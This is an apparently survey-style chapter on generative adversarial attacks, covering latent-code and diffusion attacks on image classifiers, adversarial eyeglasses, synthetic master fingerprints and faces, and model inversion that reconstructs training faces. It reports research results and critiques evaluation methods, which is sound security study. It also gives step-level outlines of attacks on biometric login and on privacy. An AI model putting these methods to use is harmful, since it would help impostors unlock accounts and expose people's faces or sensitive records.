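The attack of Song and colleagues starts with a class-conditional generator g(z, y), which takes a latent code z and a label y and draws an image of that class. They used an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose training includes a classifier c that predicts the labels of real and generated images. The generator learns to draw images that look real and that c assigns to the requested class. The target model plays no part in this training. The attacker then keeps the generator fixed and searches its latent codes:

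1. Choose the class to draw, y_source, and the wrong label, y_target. Pick a random code z⁰ and set z = z⁰.
2. Generate the image g(z, y_source), run it through the target, and compute the gradient of a loss L with respect to z.
3. Change z slightly to lower the loss. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500 in the experiments.
4. Keep the image if the target labels it y_target. Otherwise start again with a new random code.

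The loss is L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and

- L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)). Here f(y | x) is the probability that the target gives to label y, so L₀ falls as the target becomes more confident in the wrong label.
- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − r, 0). This penalises each of the m numbers in the code for moving more than a small distance r from its starting value. Without it, every search for a given class might end at the same image.
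- L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)). This keeps the auxiliary classifier's label at the intended class. It helps only if c and the target make different mistakes.

Song and colleagues set λ₂ to 0 in all the MNIST experiments and to 100 for house numbers and faces. With λ₂ at 0, the auxiliary classifier had no influence on the search for adversarial digits, so only the generator's training kept them recognisable.

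The search uses the target's gradient as a discriminative attack does, but over latent codes instead of pixels. The attacker can also add a small perturbation to the generated image and optimise the perturbation together with the code. If she then replaces the generator with a list of test images, so that the code only picks one of them, the attack becomes much like FGSM or PGD.

Tsai (2018), in *Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs*, trains the generator against the target. One term of the training loss penalises only the images that the target does not yet give the chosen wrong label. When Tsai penalised every image, the generator kept increasing the target's confidence in that label, and 1s and 7s intended to be labelled "2" grew spots at the top and bottom that made them look more like 2s. After training, the generator makes a new image from each new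 latent code without any search.

### The test on certified classifiers

Song and colleagues attacked two MNIST classifiers that had certified defences, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Kolter and Wong. For many digits, these defences come with a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. The search kept only images that the classifier mislabelled, accepting any wrong label, and produced 1,000 of each digit against each classifier.

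Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then labelled each image as a digit or "N/A", and the majority vote determined its label. The same procedure gave the correct label for 99.6% of real MNIST digits. The table shows how often the majority chose the intended digit.

| Certified classifier | Generated 1s | Generated 8s | All generated digits | Certificate's limit on perturbation attacks, ε = 0.1 |
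|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 48.3% | 96.8% | 86.6% | 35.0% |
| Kolter and Wong | 57.3% | 96.3% | 88.8% | 5.8% |

The last two columns have different denominators. The 86.6% is a share of generated images that had already fooled the classifier. The 35.0% is an upper bound on the share of ordinary MNIST digits for which a perturbation of up to 0.1 can fool the classifier. The 86.6% also does not measure how hard the images were to find, because each image counts once whether the search succeeded immediately or needed a hundred restarts.

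The experiment did not break the certificates. To do that, an attacker would need a mislabelled image within 0.1 of a digit that the certificate covers. Song and colleagues also say that their attack belongs to a different threat model.

An attacker could also defeat a certificate with a perturbation larger than the certificate covers. Song and colleagues ran PGD with ε = 0.31 against the first classifier and ε = 0.2 against the second, and it succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time. They showed workers an attack image beside a real digit and asked which was synthetic. Workers picked out the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated ones less often, at 76.8% and 78.2%, which is still much better than chance.

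Adversarial training did not stop the attack either. In a targeted attack on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, people gave the intended label to 85.2% of the generated images that fooled the network. The best published perturbation attack on that network succeeded on 10.4% of digits, but the two percentages again have different denominators.

### What the attack needs, and how well it transfers

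The search needs white-box access because the gradient has to pass back through the target model to the latent code. The attacker also needs plenty of data. Song and colleagues assumed that an attacker can get many images. They trained the generator on every available image, including the test images, but trained their own classifiers only on the training images.

Transfer was measured by running other classifiers on the images that were made against the Mądry network and that people had labelled as the intended class. The table shows each classifier's accuracy.

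| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Generated digits | Generated digits plus a perturbation of up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry architecture, ordinary training | 99.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 99.3% | 92.7% | 73.8% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 99.4% | 93.7% | 84.9% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, certified | 95.8% | 77.1% | 78.1% |
| Kolter and Wong, certified | 98.2% | 84.3% | 63.0% |

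Without the added perturbation, the three uncertified classifiers lost only four to seven percentage points of accuracy, so most of their loss came from the perturbation. It is as large as the Mądry contest allowed and three times the size the certificates cover. A realistic digit that fools one classifier is therefore unlikely to fool another, at least on MNIST.

### Searching near an existing input

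An attacker without gradients can still search latent codes, as Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had shown the year before. Their attack starts from a real image x. They trained a GAN on unlabelled images, and then trained an inverter, I, which turns an image into a latent code from which the generator can approximately redraw it. The attacker looks for the nearest code that changes the label:

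minimise ‖z − I(x)‖, subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

Like DeepFool, the attack seeks the smallest change that alters the label, but it measures distance between latent codes. The attacker picks 5,000 random codes close to I(x), generates an image from each, and queries the target. If no label changes, she extends the range by 0.01 and tries again. When labels do change, she keeps the image whose code is nearest to I(x). Starting with a wide range and repeatedly narrowing it takes about a quarter of the time.

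The method needs only the labels a classifier outputs, so it also works on a random forest, which is built from decision trees and has no gradient. But it uses many queries. The average distance needed to fool LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits, was 1.61. Reaching that distance in steps of 0.01 would take about 800,000 queries, or perhaps 200,000 with the faster version. HopSkipJumpAttack, which also needs only labels, found small perturbations of much larger images with 20,000 queries.

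Latent codes are especially useful for text, because an attacker cannot add faint noise to a sentence. Zhao and colleagues attacked classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Given a sentence about a man grilling, one classifier correctly labeled "The man is walking his dog" a contradiction. When the attack changed the second sentence to "The person is walking a dog", the classifier labeled it as following from the first.

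### Altering the latent code of a diffusion model

GANs are difficult to train and often produce poor images, so most recent attacks of this kind use diffusion models. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) catalogues eighteen papers on diffusion-based attacks against image classifiers and distinguishes attacks that alter a latent code from attacks that guide the denoising.

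An attack on the latent code usually starts from an existing photograph:

1. Encode the photograph as a latent code and add noise to it, or use DDIM inversion, which runs a deterministic sampler backwards to find the noisy code that would reproduce the photograph.
2. Add a change δ to the noisy code.
3. Denoise the result and give the finished image to the target, or to a substitute model.
4. Pass the gradient of the loss back through the denoising steps to δ, adjust δ, and repeat.

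A diffusion model forms rough shapes first, so an attacker who starts from a noisier code can alter more of the content. This also takes more memory. According to *IDATA* (2026), memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps the gradient has to pass through. The ACA attack replaces the full gradient with an approximation that needs less memory. DiffAttack preserves the photograph's structure by using the diffusion model's attention maps, which link parts of the image to each other and to the text description.

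### Guiding each denoising step

The attacker can also start from pure noise and use the target's gradient throughout the denoising. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, do this without training a new model:

1. Choose a true label y and a wrong label t, and start from random noise.
2. Estimate the noise in the current image twice, once with the diffusion model told to draw y and once without a label. Combine the two estimates as (1 + s)·n(x, y) − s·n(x), which exaggerates the effect of the label.
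3. Remove some of this noise to get a slightly cleaner image, x̄.
4. Move x̄ a little towards the wrong label: x̄ + σ² · a · ∇log p(t | x̄). Here p is the target's probability, a is the strength of the attack, and σ² is the variance of the noise at this step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image is finished, and keep it if the target labels it t. Then adjust the starting noise with the gradient for the finished image and run the process again.

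An ordinary classifier isn't trained on half-finished images, so its gradient in step 4 may be unreliable. Collins and colleagues therefore subtract all the estimated noise at once and give the target the resulting rough preview of the finished image.

Huang and Tang compared their attack with PGD and with two other diffusion-based attacks on ImageNet. One of these, AdvDiff, also guides the denoising. The table shows success rates when the gradient came from ResNet-50 or VGG-19.

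| Attack | On ResNet-50 itself | Transfer from ResNet-50, average of nine models | On VGG-19 itself | Transfer from VGG-19, average of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.4% | 23.8% | 97.5% | 20.8% |
| DiffAttack | 87.0% | 45.6% | 93.4% | 39.3% |
| AdvDiff | 92.1% | 49.7% | 94.7% | 43.7% |
| ScoreAdv | 97.6% | 51.2% | 100% | 50.9% |

The diffusion-based attacks transferred about twice as well as PGD, but Huang and Tang define success only by the classifier's output. If a guided image really does show class t, a classifier that labels it t is correct, and other good classifiers will agree. The image still counts as a successful attack that transfers to them.

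Guidance can also fail by changing the image too little. Collins and colleagues generated images from the same noise with and without AdvDiff-style guidance and found that they looked almost the same. The diffusion model keeps the image realistic while the classifier's gradient pushes it towards the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong, which is usually only slightly different. The result can be a generated image with an ordinary small perturbation added.

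Their own attack, NatADiff, averages the target's scores over several transformed copies of the picture, because small perturbations rarely survive rotation or cropping. It also steers towards images that have features of both classes:

guidance = (1 − μ) · ω · v_true + μ · ρ · v_both

Here v_true points towards pictures of the true class and v_both towards pictures that combine it with the wrong class. The weights ω and ρ set the strength of each, and μ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Collins and colleagues report that NatADiff does about as well as earlier attacks against the model that supplies the gradient, and transfers much better to other models. But it is designed to produce pictures with features of two classes, so some may have no single correct label.

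*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) reports that guided attacks are less effective than attacks that use the target's outputs when the attacker can only query the target. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* combines the two approaches. At each denoising step, the attack queries the target once to select a competing class, and the diffusion model, which has already learned what that class looks like, supplies a direction towards it. The attack uses other queries to adjust the latent code.

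### Who decides the true label?

The intended label is an input to the generator, and the generated image may not match it. Workers disagreed with the intended label for about half of the generated 1s in the table above. A 1 is a single stroke, so a small addition can easily turn it into another digit or something that isn't a digit.

Song and colleagues argue that when the generator and the target disagree, the target is more likely to be wrong. For linear functions with random, independent weights, they derive a limit on how much a small change in the inputs can affect the average output. The limit is tighter for functions with few inputs and many outputs, like a generator, than for functions like a classifier, which turns many pixels into a few scores. They believe that neural networks behave similarly but do not prove it. The weights of a trained network are not independent, so people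 still need to look at the images.

Some published examples probably change the true label. Zhao and colleagues attacked a classifier that distinguishes photographs of churches from those of towers. To get a church labelled as a tower, the attack sharpened the roof, narrowed the building, or turned a tree into a tower. If the photograph now contains a tower, labelling it a tower is poor evidence that the classifier made a mistake. They acknowledge that their method assumes a small enough change to the latent code won't change the class. They also asked people about 20 digits, with 13 responses per question, and in 71% of the answers, people judged that the images made against LeNet looked handwritten. The questions covered how natural the digits looked and how close they were to the originals, but not which digit each image showed.

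Tsai's attack got the chosen wrong label for 64.2% of its images on the Mądry network, compared with 10.4% for the best PGD attack on the contest's list. Tsai printed samples but did not measure how many images people would label as intended. If people labeled 85% of them as intended, about the rate that Song and colleagues found against the same network, the success rate would fall to about 55%, still far above PGD's. However, Tsai's images did not have to stay within a perturbation budget.

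*AdvFoolGen*, by Ding, Thakur and Li, deliberately generates images that lie between real photographs and noise, so that people and automatic systems have trouble labelling them. On CIFAR-10, between 68.5% and 78.4% of these images changed the target classifier's label, and 60% to 65% still did after adversarial training. Ding and colleagues concede that using the original photographs' labels "is not fair for the defense", and they create extra classes for the images when retraining the target. If an image has no correct label among the original ten classes, a changed label does not show that the classifier made a mistake.

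A majority vote also hides disagreement. In Song and colleagues' experiments, all five workers agreed on a label for only about half of the images. Requiring unanimity would cut the reported success rates of 84% to 92% to roughly half. Song and colleagues had chosen digits and faces because these are easier to label than the objects in CIFAR-10. But the generated faces don't belong to real people, so the workers' opinion is the only standard for labeling them male or female.

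### Testing whether people notice

People may agree on what an image shows and still see that someone has altered it. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines unrestricted adversarial examples more narrowly than Song and colleagues do. It requires that the attacker start from a real image, that most people give the altered image the same label as the original, and that the altered image look about as unmodified as real images do. This definition excludes images made from scratch.

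The study tested three attacks that change colours and three that use diffusion models. The target was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist small perturbations. Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". An attack counted as imperceptible only if its average rating was within 0.2 of the average for real images, with statistical evidence that the difference was that small. Failing to find a significant difference was not enough, because a study with too few participants could miss a real one.

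| Attack | Success on the target | People's rating, altered images | People's rating, real images | GPT-4o's rating, altered images | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | −0.91 | 1,329 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | −1.41 | 548 |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | −1.50 | 147 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | −1.51 | 696 |
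| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1,865 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.63 | 793 |

None of the six attacks passed. AdvPP came closest, but it rarely fooled the target. Natural Color Fool fooled the target most often and looked the most altered. The adversarially trained target probably made the attacks more visible, because fooling it takes larger changes. The raters were also looking for alterations, which someone glancing at a picture online might miss.

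*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) reports a smaller study with more favorable results for DiffAttack. Eight people saw images one at a time and judged 57.0% of DiffAttack's to be original, compared with 11.5% and 19.2% for two attacks that perturb pixels. They judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original, and an undetectable attack would have scored about the same. DiffAttack's rate therefore doesn't show that its images were undetectable, even though it is close to what guessing would produce.

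Fazlija and colleagues also checked whether automated scores could replace human judgments. The Fréchet distance compares the statistics of two sets of images, using features computed by a neural network. Natural Color Fool scored best on it and AdvPP worst, the reverse of the human ranking. The number of images may explain part of this, because the score tends to be worse for small sets and AdvPP had only about 240 successful images to Natural Color Fool's 2,700. Among 15 measures that compare each altered image with its original, TOPIQ agreed best with human judgments, but its correlation with them was rarely above 0.3.

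GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rated four of the attacks as easy to spot, as people did. It was much less reliable on the other two, which people also found hardest to detect, and its average rating for AdvPP's images was positive.

The cost of human judges helps explain why many papers rely on automated scores. A study of the kind Fazlija and colleagues propose costs about £215 for 50 participants, or roughly 4 pence per rating. At that rate, the 50,000 labels Song and colleagues collected for each certified classifier would cost over £2,000. GPT-4o, by comparison, could rate nearly 3,000 images for $4.90.

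Even a careful study of whether images look altered does not establish their true labels. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's output as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object drawn abstractly. Their participants rated how real these images looked but did not name the objects in them, so some of ACA's 42.8% success rate may come from images that no longer show what the originals did.

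## Can generated inputs impersonate a person or expose training data?

An attacker can use a generator to make an input that a face or fingerprint reader matches to a particular person, or to many people at once. She can also use one to find out what the people in a model's training data look like. In both cases, she adjusts the generator or searches its latent codes until the target model gives the output she wants.

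### Eyeglass frames, computed and generated

The best-known printed eyeglass frames come from a discriminative attack by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*. Working on digital photographs, they could make a face-recognition network name any chosen celebrity by changing the pixels of a face by 1.7 brightness levels on average. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, so such a faint change would not survive on a real face. They therefore changed only the area of the frames, about 6.5% of the image, and let the colours there vary freely:

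minimise over r: Σ L(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over several photographs x of the attacker, and L is the loss for the label t of the person she wants to impersonate. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and keeping it low makes the pattern smooth enough for a camera to capture. NPS, the non-printability score, is high for colours that the printer cannot reproduce. At each step the search also shifts and rotates the frames slightly, so the pattern still works when the glasses slip. Printing a pair of frames cost about $0.22.

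Three of the researchers wore the frames, and each tried to pass as two randomly chosen people. Four of the six attempts succeeded on at least 87% of the photographs, and the other two on about 16%. When success also required a minimum confidence from the network, the success rate of a man impersonating the actress Milla Jovovich fell from 87.9% to 48.5%, and the rates for the two weakest attempts fell to zero. The researchers knew the networks' parameters, and the wearers kept a neutral expression while being photographed from a fixed distance in a windowless room.

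Two years later, in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), the same group trained a generator to design the frames. The set-up resembles AdvGAN's, but the generator turns 25 random numbers into a pattern for the frames, and the discriminator compares that pattern with real designs collected from the web. Each generator update combines two gradients, weighted 0.25 for looking like real glasses and 0.75 for fooling the target model. Training stops once the target model misidentifies the wearer, so an attacker normally needs a new generator for each person they want to impersonate.

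The two methods did about equally well on digital photographs, with impersonation rates between 88% and 100%. On video of people wearing the glasses, the generated designs succeeded in 68% of the images on average, and the older method's computed designs in 31%. This comparison probably favours the generator, because the researchers often picked another person to impersonate when a generated design failed. They went through 22 people to get 12 results, then compared the older method on those 12. At the stricter confidence thresholds, the generated designs succeeded in about 37% of the images.

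The computed frames averaged 68% in the 2016 test. Their lower score in 2018 may be due to the new target networks, which the researchers had trained on photographs with glasses added so that ordinary glasses would not cause errors.

The generated designs also looked more natural than those made by the older method. When 301 people judged pictures of glasses, they called real designs "real" 61% of the time and generated ones 47% of the time. For the designs used in the physical tests, they answered "real" 45% of the time for the generator's and 34% for the older method's.

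A pair of glasses can also work for many wearers if they only need to avoid recognition. Generators trained on photographs of 100 people produced ten pairs that let at least 92% of the remaining people avoid recognition. However, *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, reports that flat accessories can be detected by anti-spoofing checks and work less well against commercial systems. Researchers have turned to three-dimensional shapes to avoid both problems.

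### One fingerprint that matches many people

The glasses help an attacker pass as one chosen person, but a thief with a stolen phone only needs to pass as its owner, whoever that is. A phone's fingerprint sensor is too small to read a whole fingertip, so the phone stores several partial prints during set-up and unlocks if a new reading matches any of them. A *MasterPrint* is a real or synthetic partial print that matches the prints of many people.

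Earlier researchers had built synthetic MasterPrints as lists of ridge endings and forks, which is not something an attacker can press against a sensor. Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017), in *DeepMasterPrints*, produced complete images. They trained a GAN on real fingerprints and then searched its latent codes with an evolutionary algorithm, because a fingerprint matcher reports matches but gives no gradient:

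1. Draw a set of latent codes, each a list of 100 numbers, and generate a print from each.
2. Run every print through the matcher and count how many people it matches.
3. Use the best codes to estimate which values, and which combinations of values, lead to high counts.
4. Draw new codes from that estimate and repeat. The search ran for three days per print.

The matcher's false-match rate is the probability that it accepts two prints from different people as the same. Bontrager and colleagues had 12 partial prints from each of 720 people. They used half the people for the search and tested on the other half. Since a print has 12 chances to match each person, an ordinary print should on average match a share of people no greater than 12 times the false-match rate.

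The table gives the share of people whose fingerprints matched a single generated print. The search used the commercial matcher VeriFinger, but not NIST's open-source matcher Bozorth3 or the commercial matcher Innovatrics.

| False-match rate | Most an ordinary print should match | VeriFinger, people used in the search | VeriFinger, new people | Bozorth3, new people | Innovatrics, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
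| 0.01% | 0.12% | 6.94% | 1.11% | 0% | 0.83% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 29.44% | 22.50% | 2.78% | 3.61% |
| 1% | 12% | 89.44% | 76.67% | 31.39% | 25.28% |

Bontrager and colleagues consider a false match rate of 0.1% realistic, because 1% is too insecure and 0.01% would reject too many genuine users. At 0.1%, one generated print matched more than a fifth of the new people on VeriFinger, nearly 19 times the maximum expected for an ordinary print.

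The print worked much worse on the other matchers. Bontrager and colleagues describe it as around 30 times better than an average fingerprint on Bozorth3, but they seem to ignore the 12 chances that any print gets. With those chances included, the advantage at the 0.1% setting could be as small as 2.3 times on Bozorth3 and three times on Innovatrics. At the same setting, a print from a generator trained on inked fingerprints matched 23.06% of people on Bozorth3 but only 0.83% on Innovatrics. An attacker who cannot test her print on the right matcher would therefore have little idea how well it will work.

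The attacker needs a copy of the matcher and a collection of other people's prints, but no information about the victim's fingerprint. The experiments compared image files, so they don't show how well the attack would work with an artificial finger.

### Master faces

Face-verification systems usually work with embeddings. A network M turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system accepts two photographs as the same person if their lists are close enough. A *master face* is a generated face whose embedding is close to those of many people. To make one, the attacker searches for the latent code z that gives the most matches:

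maximise over z: the number of people x for whom M(G(z)) and M(x) are within the threshold θ

*Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) described an early version of the search that took less than a day on an ordinary PC without a graphics processor. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) improved the search with a small network that predicts which codes are promising. Each code has 512 numbers, so there are many possible codes to search, and the network helps select 22 to test from 1,000 candidates.

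They attacked three systems, FaceNet, SphereFace and Dlib, using photographs of 5,749 people from a public collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild. They set the false-match rate at about 0.1% for FaceNet and SphereFace, and used the recommended threshold for Dlib. In some cases, a single face matched more than 20% of the people. To match more people, they removed everyone the first face had matched, searched for another face, and repeated this. Nine faces together matched between 40% and 60% of the people. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, nine ordinary faces should match at most 0.9% on average.

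They also tried a shortcut, and its failure shows why the attack needs a good face generator. They found nine points in Dlib's embedding space close enough to match 91.63% of the people, then trained another network to turn embeddings into pictures. Dlib's detector recognised only two of the nine resulting pictures as faces, and the best one matched about 2% of the people.

How well master faces work on strangers is much less certain. For the nine-face result, Shmelkin and colleagues counted matches among the same people they had used in the search. With fingerprints, the match rate on new people was sometimes close to the original and sometimes much lower, as in the drop from 6.94% to 1.11%. So the 40% to 60% figure is a poor guide to how many strangers' accounts the nine faces would open. The 2020 paper claims only that its faces generalise "in some cases", and proposes using several face-recognition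 systems in the search to improve this. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) gives such an algorithm, which averages each face's scores on two systems.

*Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022) extended the attack to six systems that use ordinary photographs and two that use three-dimensional scans. Master faces matched 40% to 50% of people on the three-dimensional systems. This shows that the weakness is common, but an attacker also needs a face that works on a system she could not use in her search.

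### Reconstructing what a model has learned

In *model inversion*, the attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct what its training data looked like. An attacker targeting the face login from the first section would try to produce a picture of Alice from the model that recognises her. In model extraction, the attacker copies the model instead.

In 2015, Fredrikson and others reconstructed faces from neural networks trained for face recognition. The basic method resembles a perturbation attack with no limit on how much the image can change. The attacker repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels in whatever direction raises the probability the model assigns to a label such as "Alice". This works on simple models, but a deep network gives high probabilities to many images that look nothing like a face. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017), by Hitaj and others, warns that the search can end at one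 of these images, or at a vague prototype that barely resembles the training photographs.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, addressed this by restricting the search to the output of a generator. The attacker trains a GAN on public photographs of other people, so that it learns what faces look like in general, and then searches its latent codes for Alice. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give the objective that most recent attacks share:

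minimise over z: −log p(y | G(z)) + λ · L_prior(z)

Here p(y | G(z)) is the probability that the target gives to the chosen person y for the generated image, so the first term is the cross-entropy loss for that person. The prior term, L_prior, penalises images that look unlike the public photographs, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The search may return a distorted image that scores well if λ is too small, or an ordinary face that the target doesn't confidently classify as anyone if λ is too large.

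Zhang and colleagues also proved that more accurate models are more vulnerable to inversion. An accurate model has learned a strong link between a person's features and their name, and an attacker can use that link to recover the features from the name.

Later attacks changed most parts of this method. In 2022, Struppek and others separated the generator from the target, so that one ready-made GAN could be used to attack many models. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, searched for a varied set of images for each class instead of a single best one, and tested this on faces and chest X-rays. According to *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025), PPDG-MI retrains the generator on the attack's first reconstructions, which brings its output closer to the private photographs, and then searches again.

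### Inversion with scores or labels alone

An attacker who can only query the target can run the same search using a substitute model's gradients. In *GAMIN*, Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019) trained the substitute and the generator together and recovered recognisable digits for up to 60% of an MNIST classifier's labels.

When the target returns only labels, the attacker can still locate the region of inputs labelled "Alice". BREP-MI, which Kahla and others introduced in 2022, starts from a latent code whose image already gets that label and tests other codes on a sphere around it. *PPO-MI* (2025) explains that their labels indicate a direction towards the chosen class. BREP-MI uses this direction to move away from the decision boundary, since an image deep inside the region is more likely to look like a typical photograph of Alice. HopSkipJumpAttack also derives a direction from labels, but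 uses it to stay near the boundary, where the change to the original image is smallest.

LOKT, a later attack, uses the target's labels to train a GAN that includes a classifier. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on that classifier. According to the survey *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025), LOKT outperformed earlier label-only attacks by more than 15% on several benchmarks.

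*From Head to Tail* (2025) reports that existing label-only attacks need at least one image that the target model already labels as the chosen person, and may need millions of queries. It proposes the more modest aim of exposing as many people as possible with few queries. The attacker sends the model about 2,500 images and concentrates on the people whose names it returns most often. People whose names are never returned are harder to expose, so the risk varies greatly from person to person.

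What the attacker learns also depends on what the class represents. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) points out that an attacker with only labels can aim for a representative member of a class, but not a particular training image. A representative image of a dog reveals almost nothing private, but if the class is one person, the image may reveal that person's face. A typical image of a rare disease might also disclose something sensitive, even without a name.

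*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) applies inversion to models from which a developer has tried to remove some of the training data. The attacker tries to reconstruct each class from the altered model. If reconstruction fails for only one class, that class is probably the one the developer removed, so the attacker can learn what someone asked to have deleted.

### An attack from inside joint training

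In collaborative learning, several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Each trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the parameters. Hospitals might do this to avoid exchanging patients' scans. But every participant can see the shared model throughout training, so a dishonest one has white-box access.

Hitaj and others showed how such a participant can use a GAN to find out about another participant's data:

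1. The attacker takes the latest shared model and uses it as the discriminator.
2. She trains a generator to produce images that the model assigns to the victim's class.
3. She adds these images to her own training data under a false label, trains on them, and shares the resulting changes.
4. The victim's next round of training has to separate the real images from the false ones, so the shared model learns more detail about the real ones. The attacker returns to step 1.

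Ordinary model inversion starts after training and does not change the target model. In this attack, the false labels influence what the model learns, so it is partly a poisoning attack. Hitaj and others argue that it reveals more than ordinary inversion because GANs produce images close to the real data. However, the generator learns what a class looks like rather than which images are in it. The attack reveals the most when all the images in the victim's class show the same person.

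### Does the reconstruction look like the person?

Researchers usually judge a reconstruction with a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs as the target model. They count the attack as a success if the second classifier also labels the generated image "Alice". Many recent papers report success rates above 90% on this test.

Adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on the same data, so the second classifier may make the same mistake as the target. Ho and colleagues checked this by showing Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model, each reconstruction with four real photographs of the person and asking whether the pictures showed the same individual. The table gives five of their 27 tests. The target is a ResNet18 trained on FaceScrub in the first three and a VGG16 trained on CelebA in the last two.

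| Attack | Public images used for the generator | Success by second classifier | Success by Gemini 2.0 | Images rejected by Gemini that the second classifier accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA | FFHQ (photographs) | 91.39% | 28.37% | 90.09% |
| IFGMI | FFHQ (photographs) | 95.85% | 34.46% | 94.60% |
| IFGMI | MetFaces (artworks) | 72.50% | 1.56% | 72.21% |
| PLGMI | CelebA (photographs) | 98.73% | 73.73% | 99.49% |
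| PLGMI | FFHQ (photographs) | 88.67% | 48.47% | 88.49% |

In the first test, the second classifier accepted 94.58% of the images that Gemini rated as good likenesses and 90.09% of those it did not, so acceptance is very weak evidence of likeness. The gap between acceptance and likeness was widest when the generator was trained on artworks and smallest when it was trained on CelebA, which also supplied the target's training data. An attacker seems to expose much more by using public photographs similar to those the target was trained on.

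As a control, Ho and colleagues compared the PPA images that did not show the right person with an equal number of ordinary photographs of strangers, each with a randomly assigned name. The second classifier accepted 89.04% of the failed reconstructions but only 0.94% of the strangers. The search must therefore be adding something to the images that both classifiers respond to and that has little to do with likeness.

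Gemini also makes mistakes with real photographs, recognising the same person 93.84% of the time and wrongly matching different people 4.41% of the time. It may also be stricter about generated faces than about real ones, which would make the attacks look weaker than they are. But errors of a few percentage points are too small to explain the gap between 28% and 91%. Inversion can still do harm, since Gemini accepted almost 80% of the reconstructions in the most successful tests.

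### Deceiving a model and learning from it

Ho and colleagues point out that a failed reconstruction can be an adversarial example. With f(x) as the target's label for an image and o(x) as its true label, the possible results of a search for Alice are:

- Successful inversion: f(x) = Alice and o(x) = Alice.
- Failed inversion that the target accepts: f(x) = Alice and o(x) ≠ Alice.

The failed inversion meets the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example. Here o(x) refers to whether the image looks like Alice, since even a perfect reconstruction is not a photograph of her.

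The two searches are also nearly the same. Song and colleagues' attack on digit classifiers minimises −log p for the wrong label, and model inversion minimises −log p for Alice. Song and colleagues make the generator draw a digit from a different class than that label, so that the target will be wrong. In model inversion, the generator can draw any face, and the attacker hopes the result is Alice's. The prior term favours realistic faces, but only the target's prediction ties the face to Alice, so the search succeeds only where what the target has learned about her is correct.

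A master face works only if the target model makes mistakes. One face cannot closely resemble a thousand different people, so most of its matches must be errors. The eyeglasses also depend on an error, because a person looking at the wearer would see the same man in unusual glasses, not Milla Jovovich.

If a developer could remove every such error, unrestricted adversarial examples would disappear, but inversion would become more reliable because any realistic image that the model labelled "Alice" would look like her. Zhang and colleagues' proof, which links a model's accuracy to its vulnerability to inversion, is consistent with this.

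An attacker could also hold a successful reconstruction up to the face login's camera. Sharif and colleagues note that anti-spoofing checks can catch this kind of impersonation. Those checks don't protect Alice's privacy, because the attacker already has the picture.

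## What does each attack require, and what does it put at risk?

An attacker who has a copy of the target model can perturb a photograph in seconds, and the model's owner sees nothing until the attacker submits it. If the attacker has to query the target instead, the owner may notice. The table compares five kinds of attack, using figures from experiments on research models and a few commercial services. These figures give orders of magnitude, not what an attack on a particular system would require.

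| Attack | Goal | Knowledge | Queries to the target | Data | Computing | Limits on the input | Traces | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box perturbation | Wrong label for one image | Parameters | None beforehand | The image | Under a second to a few minutes | Within ε of the original | The altered image | One wrong decision |
| Black-box perturbation | Wrong label for one image | Scores or labels | Dozens to tens of thousands per image, or a few thousand once to train a substitute | The image, and about 100 samples for a substitute | Little, apart from training a substitute | Within ε, but ε often has to be larger | Many similar queries | One wrong decision per search, more with a substitute |
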